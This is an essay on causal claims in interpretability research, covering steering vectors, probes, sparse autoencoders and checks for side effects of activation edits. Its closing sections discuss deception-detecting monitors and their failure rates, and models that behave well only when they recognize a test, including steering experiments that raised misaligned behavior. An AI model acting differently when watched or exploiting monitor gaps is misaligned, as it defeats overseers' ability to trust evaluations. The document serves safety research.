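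The same thing could happen in a language model. Harmful requests might raise the activation along a direction only in long conversations, while that direction might affect refusal only in short ones. A probe trained on long conversations and a steering test on short ones would then both succeed, even though harmful requests never affect refusal through that direction. To rule this out, Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping background conditions stable, blocking the other paths, and checking whether the input still changes the output.

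They also defend their own theory of constitution, which develops the earlier proposal about fat-handedness. On this theory, the constituents of a behavior are a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the behavior, including any found later, also changes at least one part in the set. In a footnote, they mention that Woodward rejects the term "common cause" here, because it must be possible to fix two effects of a common cause independently. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on the term.

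Woodward's description is clearer for features. An edit changes the activation vector, and the new value of harmfulness follows from the vector by arithmetic, not by a separate route.

### What an edit does to a feature

An activation edit changes the vector h, and the feature's value changes with it because the feature is defined in terms of h. Since h does not cause the feature's value, a causal graph should not have an arrow between them. The definition also guarantees that the right edit to h will change the feature exactly as intended, so this success is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

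The feature and what happens in later layers can be fixed independently, so the feature could cause what happens there, but whether it does remains an open question. Woodward discusses a similar case in neuroscience. Ion channels are parts of a neuron's membrane, and the voltage across the membrane affects how well they conduct. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at chosen levels, regardless of what the channels did. Other interventions can change the channels while the clamp holds the voltage fixed. The voltage and the conductances are therefore distinct enough for one to cause the other, even though this might look like a whole affecting its own parts.

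A researcher can set harmfulness to any value at layer 15 and then overwrite the activations at layer 25 so that the model refuses or complies. Every combination of harmfulness and refusal is therefore possible, so harmfulness at layer 15 could cause refusal. To show that it does, the researcher still has to deal with fat-handed edits, which also change other causes of refusal, and with the different activations that can realize the same harmfulness value.

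### Dogs and animals

Some features are connected by what they represent. A text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so it can't have the first property without the second.

This restriction applies to texts, but a researcher can still raise "dog" and lower "animal" in the activation vector if the two features have different read directions. The model will produce some output, but the edited vector corresponds to no possible text, so the output can't show how the model would treat a text about a dog that is not an animal.

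A single variable with three values (no animal, a dog, some other animal) avoids the impossible combination of a dog and no animal. Suppose a model's tendency to recommend a vet is 0, 3 and 2 in these three cases. Changing another animal into a dog raises the tendency by 1, and adding a dog to a text without animals raises it by 3. Both numbers are correct, but "the effect of the dog feature" could mean either. A difference-of-means vector computed from dog texts and texts without animals corresponds to the 3, because it contains everything the model represents about animals in general. Using texts about other animals for comparison would remove most of this general animal information.

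Networks may store such concepts in a way that makes them easier to separate. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predict that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "animal". They report this pattern in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. If they are right, a researcher could change "animal" into "dog" without changing how strongly the model represents "animal". But like the earlier results on causally separable concepts, this pattern may be weak evidence, because vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway.

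### More features than dimensions

Even features with unrelated meanings can't all be set independently if they outnumber the activation vector's entries. Suppose the network in the two-feature example also represents whether a request is in French. This third feature has the value z and the write direction c = (0, 1). Since b = (0.6, 0.8), adding b to the activation is the same edit as adding 0.6a + 0.8c. The table gives three descriptions of this edit.

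| Change in harmfulness, x | Change in rudeness, y | Change in French, z | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| +0.6 | 0 | +0.8 | 1.4 |

The refusal score is Y = 2h₁ + 2.25h₂ in terms of the activation vector h, so it rises by 3 under every description. Under the first description, the whole increase comes from rudeness. Under the last, 1.2 comes from harmfulness, 1.8 from French and none from rudeness. The later layers receive only h, so no experiment on them can show which description is right.

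Reading the features causes a related problem. Suppose each feature's value is the dot product of h with that feature's read direction. If h has only two entries, the values of two features with different read directions determine h, and therefore the value of every other feature. In a vector with 4,096 entries, researchers can choose at most 4,096 feature values independently, and these determine the rest.

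Networks can partly get around this limit if most features are absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature slightly disturbed the readings of others, but a threshold at the output removed small disturbances.

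Sparse autoencoders use the same assumption to choose among descriptions. Their training penalizes the sum of the feature values, so they should represent h = (0.6, 0.8) as rudeness alone, with a sum of 1, rather than as harmfulness plus French, with a sum of 1.4. If rude requests are common and harmful requests in French are rare, this description is usually correct.

The sparsity penalty fails when the rare combination occurs. A polite, harmful request in French has x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, so h = (1, 1) and the sum is 2. But 0.25a + 1.25b also equals (1, 1), and its sum is only 1.5, so the penalty favors this second description, in which the request is very rude, slightly harmful and not in French. Preferring sparse descriptions therefore assumes something about which features occur together in the data. Sparsity can be a good reason to prefer one description of the activations, but it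 is not evidence that later layers respond to the features in that description.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same small language model. A dictionary of 512 directions had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. If a researcher put the features from both dictionaries into one causal model, the general feature would be related to the specific ones as "animal" is to "dog".

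Splitting is fairly harmless if the general feature remains accurate, but the sparsity penalty can leave gaps in it. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "animal" and (0, 1) the direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. A cat text has the activation (1, 0) and a dog text has (1, 1). Autoencoders usually keep every dictionary direction at length one, since otherwise they could reduce the penalty just by lengthening them.

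| Dictionary | Penalty on a cat text | Penalty on a dog text | Value of "animal" on a dog text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both texts exactly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty. Its "animal" feature is active on cats and inactive on dogs, because the "dog" feature has absorbed the information about animals. If a researcher ablates this "animal" feature on a dog text, nothing happens, even if later layers rely heavily on the first entry of the vector. Ablating "dog" also removes the information about animals.

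*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found this in real models by testing features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word represented the first letter instead. The paper confirmed the pattern in hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent it.

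Changing the training objective helps more. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries at once and require the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations on their own. A small dictionary has no room for a separate dog feature, so its animal feature has to activate on dogs too. The method reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B but made reconstruction slightly worse.

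### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two autoencoders can also find different features even when they have the same size, training data and objective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random initialization. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared between runs. They found similar disagreement in three language models. Autoencoders trained with the penalty described above agreed more than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

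Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They pair the features of two dictionaries as well as possible and average the similarity of their directions. With suitable design choices, the average reached 0.80, even for autoencoders that keep only the largest values. This shows that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train the dictionaries. The result is compatible with the 30 percent figure, because an average similarity and a share of matching features measure different things.

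Matched directions with an average cosine of 0.80 can also differ in important ways. If two matched unit-length directions from different dictionaries have a cosine of 0.8, steering one unit along the first adds 0.8 of the second and 0.6 of a perpendicular direction. An edit that changes one feature in the first dictionary may therefore change several in the second.

More training runs might not settle which dictionary has the right units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in an existing dictionary. It broke many of them into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, so researchers can't get the basic features just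 by using a small dictionary.

If steering along the Einstein direction changes an answer, the cause may be the Einstein feature or just one of the simpler features that make it up. Researchers can test this by adding the simpler directions separately. But the result would still depend on how the second autoencoder divided the Einstein direction, and a different division could assign the same effect to other features.

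## Tests of whether an edit isolated its target

An edit can have a perfect success rate even if it has a side effect or works through a dormant pathway. Researchers can look for these problems by running the same model again under different conditions. Even an edit that passes every check below may have changed something that nobody measured.

### Random directions and random networks

Pushing activations hard enough in almost any direction can change a model's output. To test whether this explains a steering result, a researcher can draw 99 random vectors, scale them to the length of the steering vector, and add each one at the same layer and token positions. If the steering vector were no different from the random vectors, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect.

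Comparing an edit with a random vector is an easy test to pass, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given feature's direction and barely changes that feature's value. Shuffling the labels gives a harder comparison. The researcher splits the original prompts into two groups at random, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, and rescales the result. The resulting vectors point in directions in which the model's activations actually vary. Neither control shows which feature is responsible for the edit's effect. A vector that mixes harmfulness with rudeness can change refusal more than either control, because both features affect refusal.

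Researchers can test whole components in a similar way. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared circuits found by different methods with randomly chosen ones. The score is the distance between a circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. But on the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, one method that selects connections by the similarity of their vectors, without making interventions, did worse than random circuits, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.74.

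In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) randomize the network instead of the direction. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in the review.

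They propose running the same method on B random networks and counting the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The experiments used 20 random networks (B = 20), so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer can therefore pass at the usual 5 percent level only if it beats all 20. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The middle layers did significantly better than the random networks at predicting parts of speech. BERT may still have learned about sentiment, since 20 networks make a weak test and its advantage over them grew in the later layers.

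These experiments used probes, but the same test works for edits. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a strong effect in an MLP with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues found accurate nonlinear maps in random networks, so both procedures can succeed without any learned mechanism. Passing the test shows that the result depends on what the network learned, which Méloux and colleagues consider a very weak requirement. They add that although a fully specified edit has a well-defined effect, the edited part isn't necessarily where the mechanism is located, because several redundant pathways may each be enough to produce the behavior.

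### Measuring other features

To detect a fat-handed edit, which directly changes features other than its target, researchers can measure those features before and after the edit. They should measure them at the edited layer, where one feature can't cause another, so every unintended change is a side effect of the edit. At a later layer, the target feature might have caused a change in another feature, such as formality.

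Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned this idea into two scores. BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "locks" and "lock" in sentences like one about a boy with some keys. The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy", singular) and should have left the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys", plural) unchanged. The researchers measured both with validation probes, which they trained on different data from the probes used to make the edits. They made the two nouns' numbers statistically independent in the validation probes' training data, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

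Completeness is how closely the target's probe matches the intended result after the edit. Selectivity is how little the other probe changes. With "distance" meaning the difference between two probabilities,

completeness = 1 − distance(target after edit, intended result)

selectivity = 1 − distance(other feature after, other feature before) / largest possible distance

If an edit is meant to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the other probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has moved 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, which is 0.73 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

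The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | How it edits the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes it until a nonlinear probe gives the new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Projects out the linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
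| RLACE | Projects out a small subspace that predicts the target | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the large difference between them comes from the kind of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation with grammatical number removed therefore corresponds to no possible input, and a probe trained on real inputs may give meaningless answers for it. If so, INLP's low score reflects the probe's unreliability on such activations as well as the effect of the edit.

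The ranking also depended on the layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so an edit that is selective at one layer may not be at another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method achieved perfect completeness, so side effects caused any loss of reliability.

More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behavior more. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most of the strengths tested. This would be expected if BERT uses the subject's number. But a high selectivity score shows only that an edit spared the features that were checked, and here only one was checked. A probe may also detect a change that doesn't affect later layers, or miss one that does.

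### Holding a side path at its original value

If a probe shows that the edit changed another feature, the researcher next measures how much of the effect went through that feature by repeating the edit and restoring the feature to its original value. In the two-feature example, restoring rudeness after adding a + 0.5b reduces the rise in the refusal score from 3.5 to 2.

When the suspected path runs through a later component, such as an attention head, the researcher can record the head's output in the unedited run and insert it in the edited run. If the effect survives, it did not depend on that head, but if it disappears, the result is harder to interpret because the head may respond to the target feature itself. Replacing the head's output would then remove part of the effect under study, just as adjusting for sleep would remove part of the effect of happiness on health.

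This check can also miss redundant paths. If two attention heads each pass on the side effect and either alone is enough, the side effect remains when only one is frozen. Researchers should therefore freeze suspected components together as well as separately.

### Reaching the same value by different edits

To check for an ambiguous manipulation, a researcher sets the feature to the same value in several ways and compares the behavior. They might steer each prompt by the amount needed to reach that value, then copy the value from several unrelated source texts, using a separate probe to confirm that it is the same each time. If the results differ, the value alone doesn't determine the effect. If they agree, the value determines the effect for the edits tested. However, edits built from the same confounded data may agree because they share the same flaw.

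*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) shows how much successful edits can differ. The researchers used 210 open-ended prompts to try to make four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, mention ten topics such as coffee, snow and yoga. One of their methods was the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an intermediate activation to read it as a prediction of the next token. They also ran it backwards to find an edit that makes a chosen token more likely.

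For the same topic, sparse autoencoder edits and logit lens edits pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder directions mostly represent words already in the text, while the logit lens directions represent words about to come. If so, "the yoga direction" could refer to a direction for text about yoga or one for the word "yoga" coming next. Steering vectors and probes pointed in similar directions, but their agreement is weak evidence because it probably arose from the researchers making both from the same 200 pairs of sentences.

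Bhalla and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens, and had a language model rate the text's coherence. The logit lens and a variant with an extra trained step succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited model's average. The other methods generally had a worse tradeoff between success and coherence, and asking the model to mention the topic worked better than any of these edits. The probes had classified every training and test sentence correctly, yet steering with them often worked poorly.

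Incoherent text is a sign that an edit has disrupted much more than its target. Fluency is weaker evidence that the edit isolated its target, since an edit meant to make a reply happier can also make it less formal while leaving it fluent.

### Setting two features together

Measuring side effects shows whether an edit to one feature changes another. Setting both features at once also shows whether researchers can separate them and whether the effect of one depends on the other. The simplest design uses four runs, one for each combination of low and high values. If raising harmfulness adds 2 to the refusal score whether rudeness is low or high, the two features' effects add up. If it adds 2 at one level of rudeness and nothing at the other, any statement of harmfulness's effect on refusal has to specify the level of rudeness.

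Part of *MIB* tests this with interchange interventions on two variables in multiple-choice questions, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the original question has options labeled A, B, C and D with the fourth one right, and the source question has options labeled P, Q, R and S with the second one right. The unedited model should answer D. Copying only the position from the source should give B, the letter of the second option in the original question. Copying only the letter should give Q. Copying both should also give Q, which distinguishes that edit from one that copies only the position.

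The table shows how often, as a percentage, edits aimed at the position had the predicted result in Gemma-2 2B on simple questions about an object's color.

| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 93 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 84 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 | 65 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 77 |

Distributed alignment search did best overall. It was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its directions as well as to choose among them. Autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. No method did well on two-digit addition, where the variable recorded whether to carry a one. The best result was 65 percent in Llama-3.1 8B, and results in Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may have no such variable or may store it nonlinearly. Failure to separate the variable therefore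 doesn't show that separation is impossible.

The number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of features. Fifty features have 1,225 pairs, and testing every pair can still miss an effect that depends on three features at once.

### Comparing the edited activation with natural ones

Researchers can check whether an edit takes the model outside its normal range by comparing the edit's size with natural differences between prompts, or by checking whether later neurons are unusually active. The edits can be large. In Bhalla and colleagues' examples for yoga, the edit strengths that worked best changed the activation vector by 30 to 90 percent of its length.

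Interchange interventions can fail this check too, even though they copy only values from real runs. Passing doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, as the experiments with planted pathways showed. The check is most useful for choosing the strength of an edit and for finding edits that need closer study.

### Certifying the size of an effect

Even a well-isolated edit may have been tested on too few prompts, or the researcher may have stopped when the numbers looked good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a claim about an edit as a statement about an average. The researcher chooses a score between 0 and 1, the population of inputs and the population of interventions. After n random trials, a simple 95 percent confidence interval for the average score is the observed average plus or minus

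√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 2,000 trials, the margin of error is about 0.03 in either direction, which is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. If the researcher checks after every trial and can stop at any time, a valid interval is wider, about 0.07 in either direction. Asiaee also uses a method that gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small's name task, this method reduced the margin to about 0.005. Certifying that restoring a set of 13 attention heads recovers at least 90 percent of the normal behavior on average took 102 trials, and certifying 95 percent took 357.

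A researcher who tests 100 directions and reports the best one has had 100 chances to get a false positive. The simplest correction is to test each direction at one hundredth of the permitted overall error rate.

The result also depends on which interventions the researcher includes. Asiaee compressed a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped unit values between images in both versions. The two networks agreed 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. The compressed network therefore behaves like the original only when few units are swapped.

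Asiaee states that certification makes an estimate trustworthy but does not show that the estimate measures the right thing. With enough trials, a researcher could certify the effect of a + 0.5b precisely and still attribute all of that effect to harmfulness.

### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's causal hierarchy to match claims to evidence. It has three levels, and evidence from one level doesn't by itself support claims at the next. They apply it to refusal:

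- An observation, such as a probe that predicts refusals, supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.
- An intervention, such as replacing activations on a set of prompts, supports the claim that editing there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the edited part is the only mechanism, or that the edit will work on new attacks.
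- A counterfactual is about one case. If a user tricked the model into answering a harmful prompt, would a different activation have made it refuse that prompt? The answer supports a claim about that run and no others.

In one survey of interpretability papers, 12 percent of claims used words from the third level, such as "encodes" or "represents", but had only observational evidence. The researchers also argue that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

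Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question. It has three steps: inferring the unobserved factors behind what happened, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. In medicine, the first step is the obstacle, because a patient who took a drug and recovered can't relive the illness without it, and nobody knows everything about their body at the time. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

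This is too pessimistic about activations, because the network's code and weights are already a complete structural model. Apart from any random numbers used to choose words, the only outside factor is the input, which the researcher has. As Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what the output would have been if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". A researcher can rerun the prompt with that activation and read the answer. If the model samples its words, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers, and rounding on some hardware can cause small differences, but neither problem is like the patient's.

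The claim is more convincing for features. The question "Would this reply have been cheerful if the model had represented the message as gloomy?" doesn't specify which of the many gloomy activation vectors to use. Rerunning the network gives an exact answer for each vector, but the answers may differ. To choose among the vectors, researchers have to decide which other features should stay the same and find out how to read those features from the activations. Controlled supervision, such as pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment, helps. But the missing information is about how the feature relates to the activations, and the average effects of setting a feature depend on it just as much as counterfactuals do.

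### A protocol for a sentiment direction

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a sentiment direction causes the tone of a model's replies. They compute the direction by subtracting the model's average activation on gloomy messages from its average on cheerful ones. Adding this vector at layer 15 raises the warmth of the replies from 3.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Before any checks, the researcher can claim only that adding the vector made replies to the test prompts warmer. The table shows how each check changes what they can claim.

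| Check | Wording if it passes | Wording if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random and shuffled-label vectors of equal length have much smaller effects | "The effect depends on this particular direction." | "Edits of this size can make replies warmer." |
| Probes find no change in formality, politeness or topic at layer 15 | "The edit raises sentiment and leaves these three features unchanged." | "The edit raises sentiment and lowers formality." |
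| Replies still become warmer with formality held fixed | "Some of the effect does not go through formality." | "We found no effect apart from the change in formality." |
| Steering and copying from different texts give equal warmth at equal sentiment | "Raising sentiment to this value makes replies warmer, whichever of these edits we use." | "Steering makes replies warmer, but copying the same value does not." |
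| Sentiment has the same effect at low and high formality | "The effect does not depend on formality." | "Sentiment makes replies warmer when formality is low." |
| Changes of natural size work, with normal activity in later layers | "Ordinary differences in sentiment affect warmth." | "The direction can control warmth when we push it beyond its normal range." |
| Lowering sentiment on cheerful messages makes replies cooler | "The warmth of these replies depends partly on sentiment." | "Raising sentiment can add warmth, but we did not find that these replies need it." |

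The results will usually be mixed. Imagine that the vector raises warmth by 1.2, far more than the random controls do, but also lowers formality. With formality held fixed, the increase in warmth falls to 0.8. A change of natural size raises warmth by 0.3, whether the researcher steers or copies the value from other texts. When the researcher sets sentiment and formality together, the same change adds 0.6 at low formality and nothing at high formality. Lowering sentiment on cheerful, informal messages makes the replies cooler by a similar amount.

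The researcher should then drop "causes the tone", because it suggests that nothing else matters and that the effect is the same everywhere. The evidence would support saying, "When this model represents a message as informal, raising sentiment at layer 15 from a typical gloomy value to a typical cheerful one makes its replies about 0.6 points warmer on our test prompts, with formality held fixed." They should add the confidence interval and list the other features they measured, so readers can see which side effects the tests haven't ruled out.

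## What safety arguments need from a feature

Some safety arguments require less than a narrow claim like the one about sentiment, and others require much more. Safety researchers use features in at least five ways, and each use depends on different premises.

### Raising an alarm

A monitor reads a probe while a model works and alerts someone when the score is high. For deception, the argument for relying on it is:

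1. In tests, the score was usually high when the model deceived someone and rarely high otherwise.
2. Scores and deception will go together in the same way in deployment.
3. So the monitor will catch most deception in deployment and raise few false alarms.

Neither premise is about what would happen if someone changed the feature. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents at work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to GLM's activations. Those activations can't have caused anything Gemini did, but a probe for falsified statements still scored 0.979, where chance is 0.5.

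That score overstates how well the monitor works. When the researchers set the threshold so that 2 percent of neutral turns triggered an alarm, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. These false alarm rates are for single turns, and an agent may take many turns in one run. If a run has 50 neutral turns and the alarms are independent, a 2 percent rate gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

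The second premise can also fail. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes sometimes respond to spurious correlations and flag honest answers. The wording of the instructions used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. However, tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the type of deception in advance.

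The monitor can work even if the feature isn't a cause of deception, though causal knowledge can help a developer judge whether the correlation will last. The feature does need to be a cause if the developer starts training the model to keep the probe's score low, because they are then trying to prevent deception by changing the feature. If the feature isn't a cause, changing it won't make the model less deceptive.

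### Deploying an edit

A developer may also steer a model in deployment to make some bad behavior rarer. The argument is:

1. In trials, this edit at this strength reduced the behavior by a known amount, and its other effects were acceptable.
2. The trials were similar enough to deployment for the results to carry over.
3. So the edit will reduce the behavior by about the same amount in deployment, at an acceptable cost.

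The first premise is about the edit's total effect, along every causal path. If a vector meant to reduce malice also makes the model more formal, and half of the benefit comes from the formality, the argument still works. For this argument, fat-handedness amounts to side effects, which the developer can measure and weigh against the benefit.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which describes directions for character traits, tested such a remedy. Researchers trained models on datasets that induced malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. One dataset contained only math questions with wrong answers, yet the model trained on it showed all three traits. Steering against a trait's direction after training reversed the change but somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

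This is good evidence that the edit works as a remedy, but weaker evidence that training produced the trait by moving activations along the same vector. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as when a painkiller relieves a headache.

Siu and colleagues compare the side effects of steering with those of further training, which can make a model forget things or change its behavior in unintended ways. A developer who deploys an edit should therefore test the edited model as thoroughly as a newly trained one, on the kinds of prompts that will trigger the edit.

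Users can report an edit's side effects only if they know about the edit. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' system card (the developer's report on its tests of them), Anthropic announced that it would secretly alter some queries and steer Claude Fable 5 to avoid helping with frontier AI development. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, and requests that trigger its classifiers now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the secret edit had worked as intended, users could not have told its side effects from the model's ordinary mistakes.

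### Auditing a model that recognizes tests

Language models often represent whether they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified current safety tests as tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its test results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

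Evaluators have started to treat this as a limit on what they can conclude. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and separately whether the models could distinguish testing from deployment. After preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

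Steering offers a possible solution. Researchers suppress the model's representation of the test, run the test anyway, and observe what the model does. The argument is:

1. The edit makes the model represent the test as real use.
2. The edit changes nothing else that affects how often the model misbehaves.
3. With the edit, the model misbehaves in m percent of runs.
4. So the model would misbehave in about m percent of similar situations in real use.

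The second premise requires something close to an ideal intervention. Nobody plans to deploy the edited model, so a side effect of the edit is a measurement error rather than a drawback to weigh against a benefit.

A conclusion about whether a feature causes a behavior can matter when deciding whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, as part of the company's safety case, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, given its alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

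### What Anthropic found by suppressing test awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in the safety tests, but it mentioned being in a test more than 80 percent of the time, according to a summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. Anthropic's researchers steered the model with sparse autoencoder features related to tests and with vectors derived from contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts introduced the scenario as either fictional or real, as Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

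Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. The table combines the published accounts.

| Model | Edit | Mentions of a test | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | One contrast vector | Fell | No change |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Another contrast vector | Fell | Rose from 0 to 8 percent |
| Opus 4.5 | Contrast vectors and autoencoder features | Fell | Little change |
| Opus 4.6 | "Testing vs. Conversation" vector | Fell | Moderate rise |
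| Opus 4.6 | Other vectors and random controls | Much smaller change | Much smaller change |

When steered with the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

In the Opus 4.5 experiments, Anthropic steered only at the model's middle layer. It also steered on tests where the model hadn't mentioned being tested, in case it had recognized the test without saying so. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, which describes these results, suggests why the two 4.5 models differed. Anthropic had trained Sonnet, but not Opus, on prompts resembling its own tests, which offered chances to misbehave. Opus may therefore have relied less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave well. The steering may also have failed to reach the representation that mattered.

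Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic again studied the effect of suppressing internal signs of test awareness, this time in Claude Mythos Preview. In the corresponding section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reads the model's internal states without editing them.

### False alarms and false reassurance

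A fat-handed edit can make an audit overestimate or underestimate a model's misbehavior. The table shows five made-up cases in which the unedited model never misbehaves in a test. For each case, it lists the rate of misbehavior after the edit and in real use.

| When the model behaves well | What the edit does | Edited test | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in tests | Removes test awareness | 8% | 8% |
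| Always | Removes test awareness and weakens concern about harm | 8% | 0% |
| Always | Removes test awareness | 0% | 0% |
| Only in tests | Removes test awareness and increases caution | 0% | 8% |
| Only in tests | Stops the model from mentioning tests but leaves the awareness | 0% | 8% |

If misbehavior rises to 8 percent, an auditor can't tell the first case from the second, which is a false alarm. If misbehavior doesn't change, the auditor could be seeing any of the last three cases, two of which give false reassurance.

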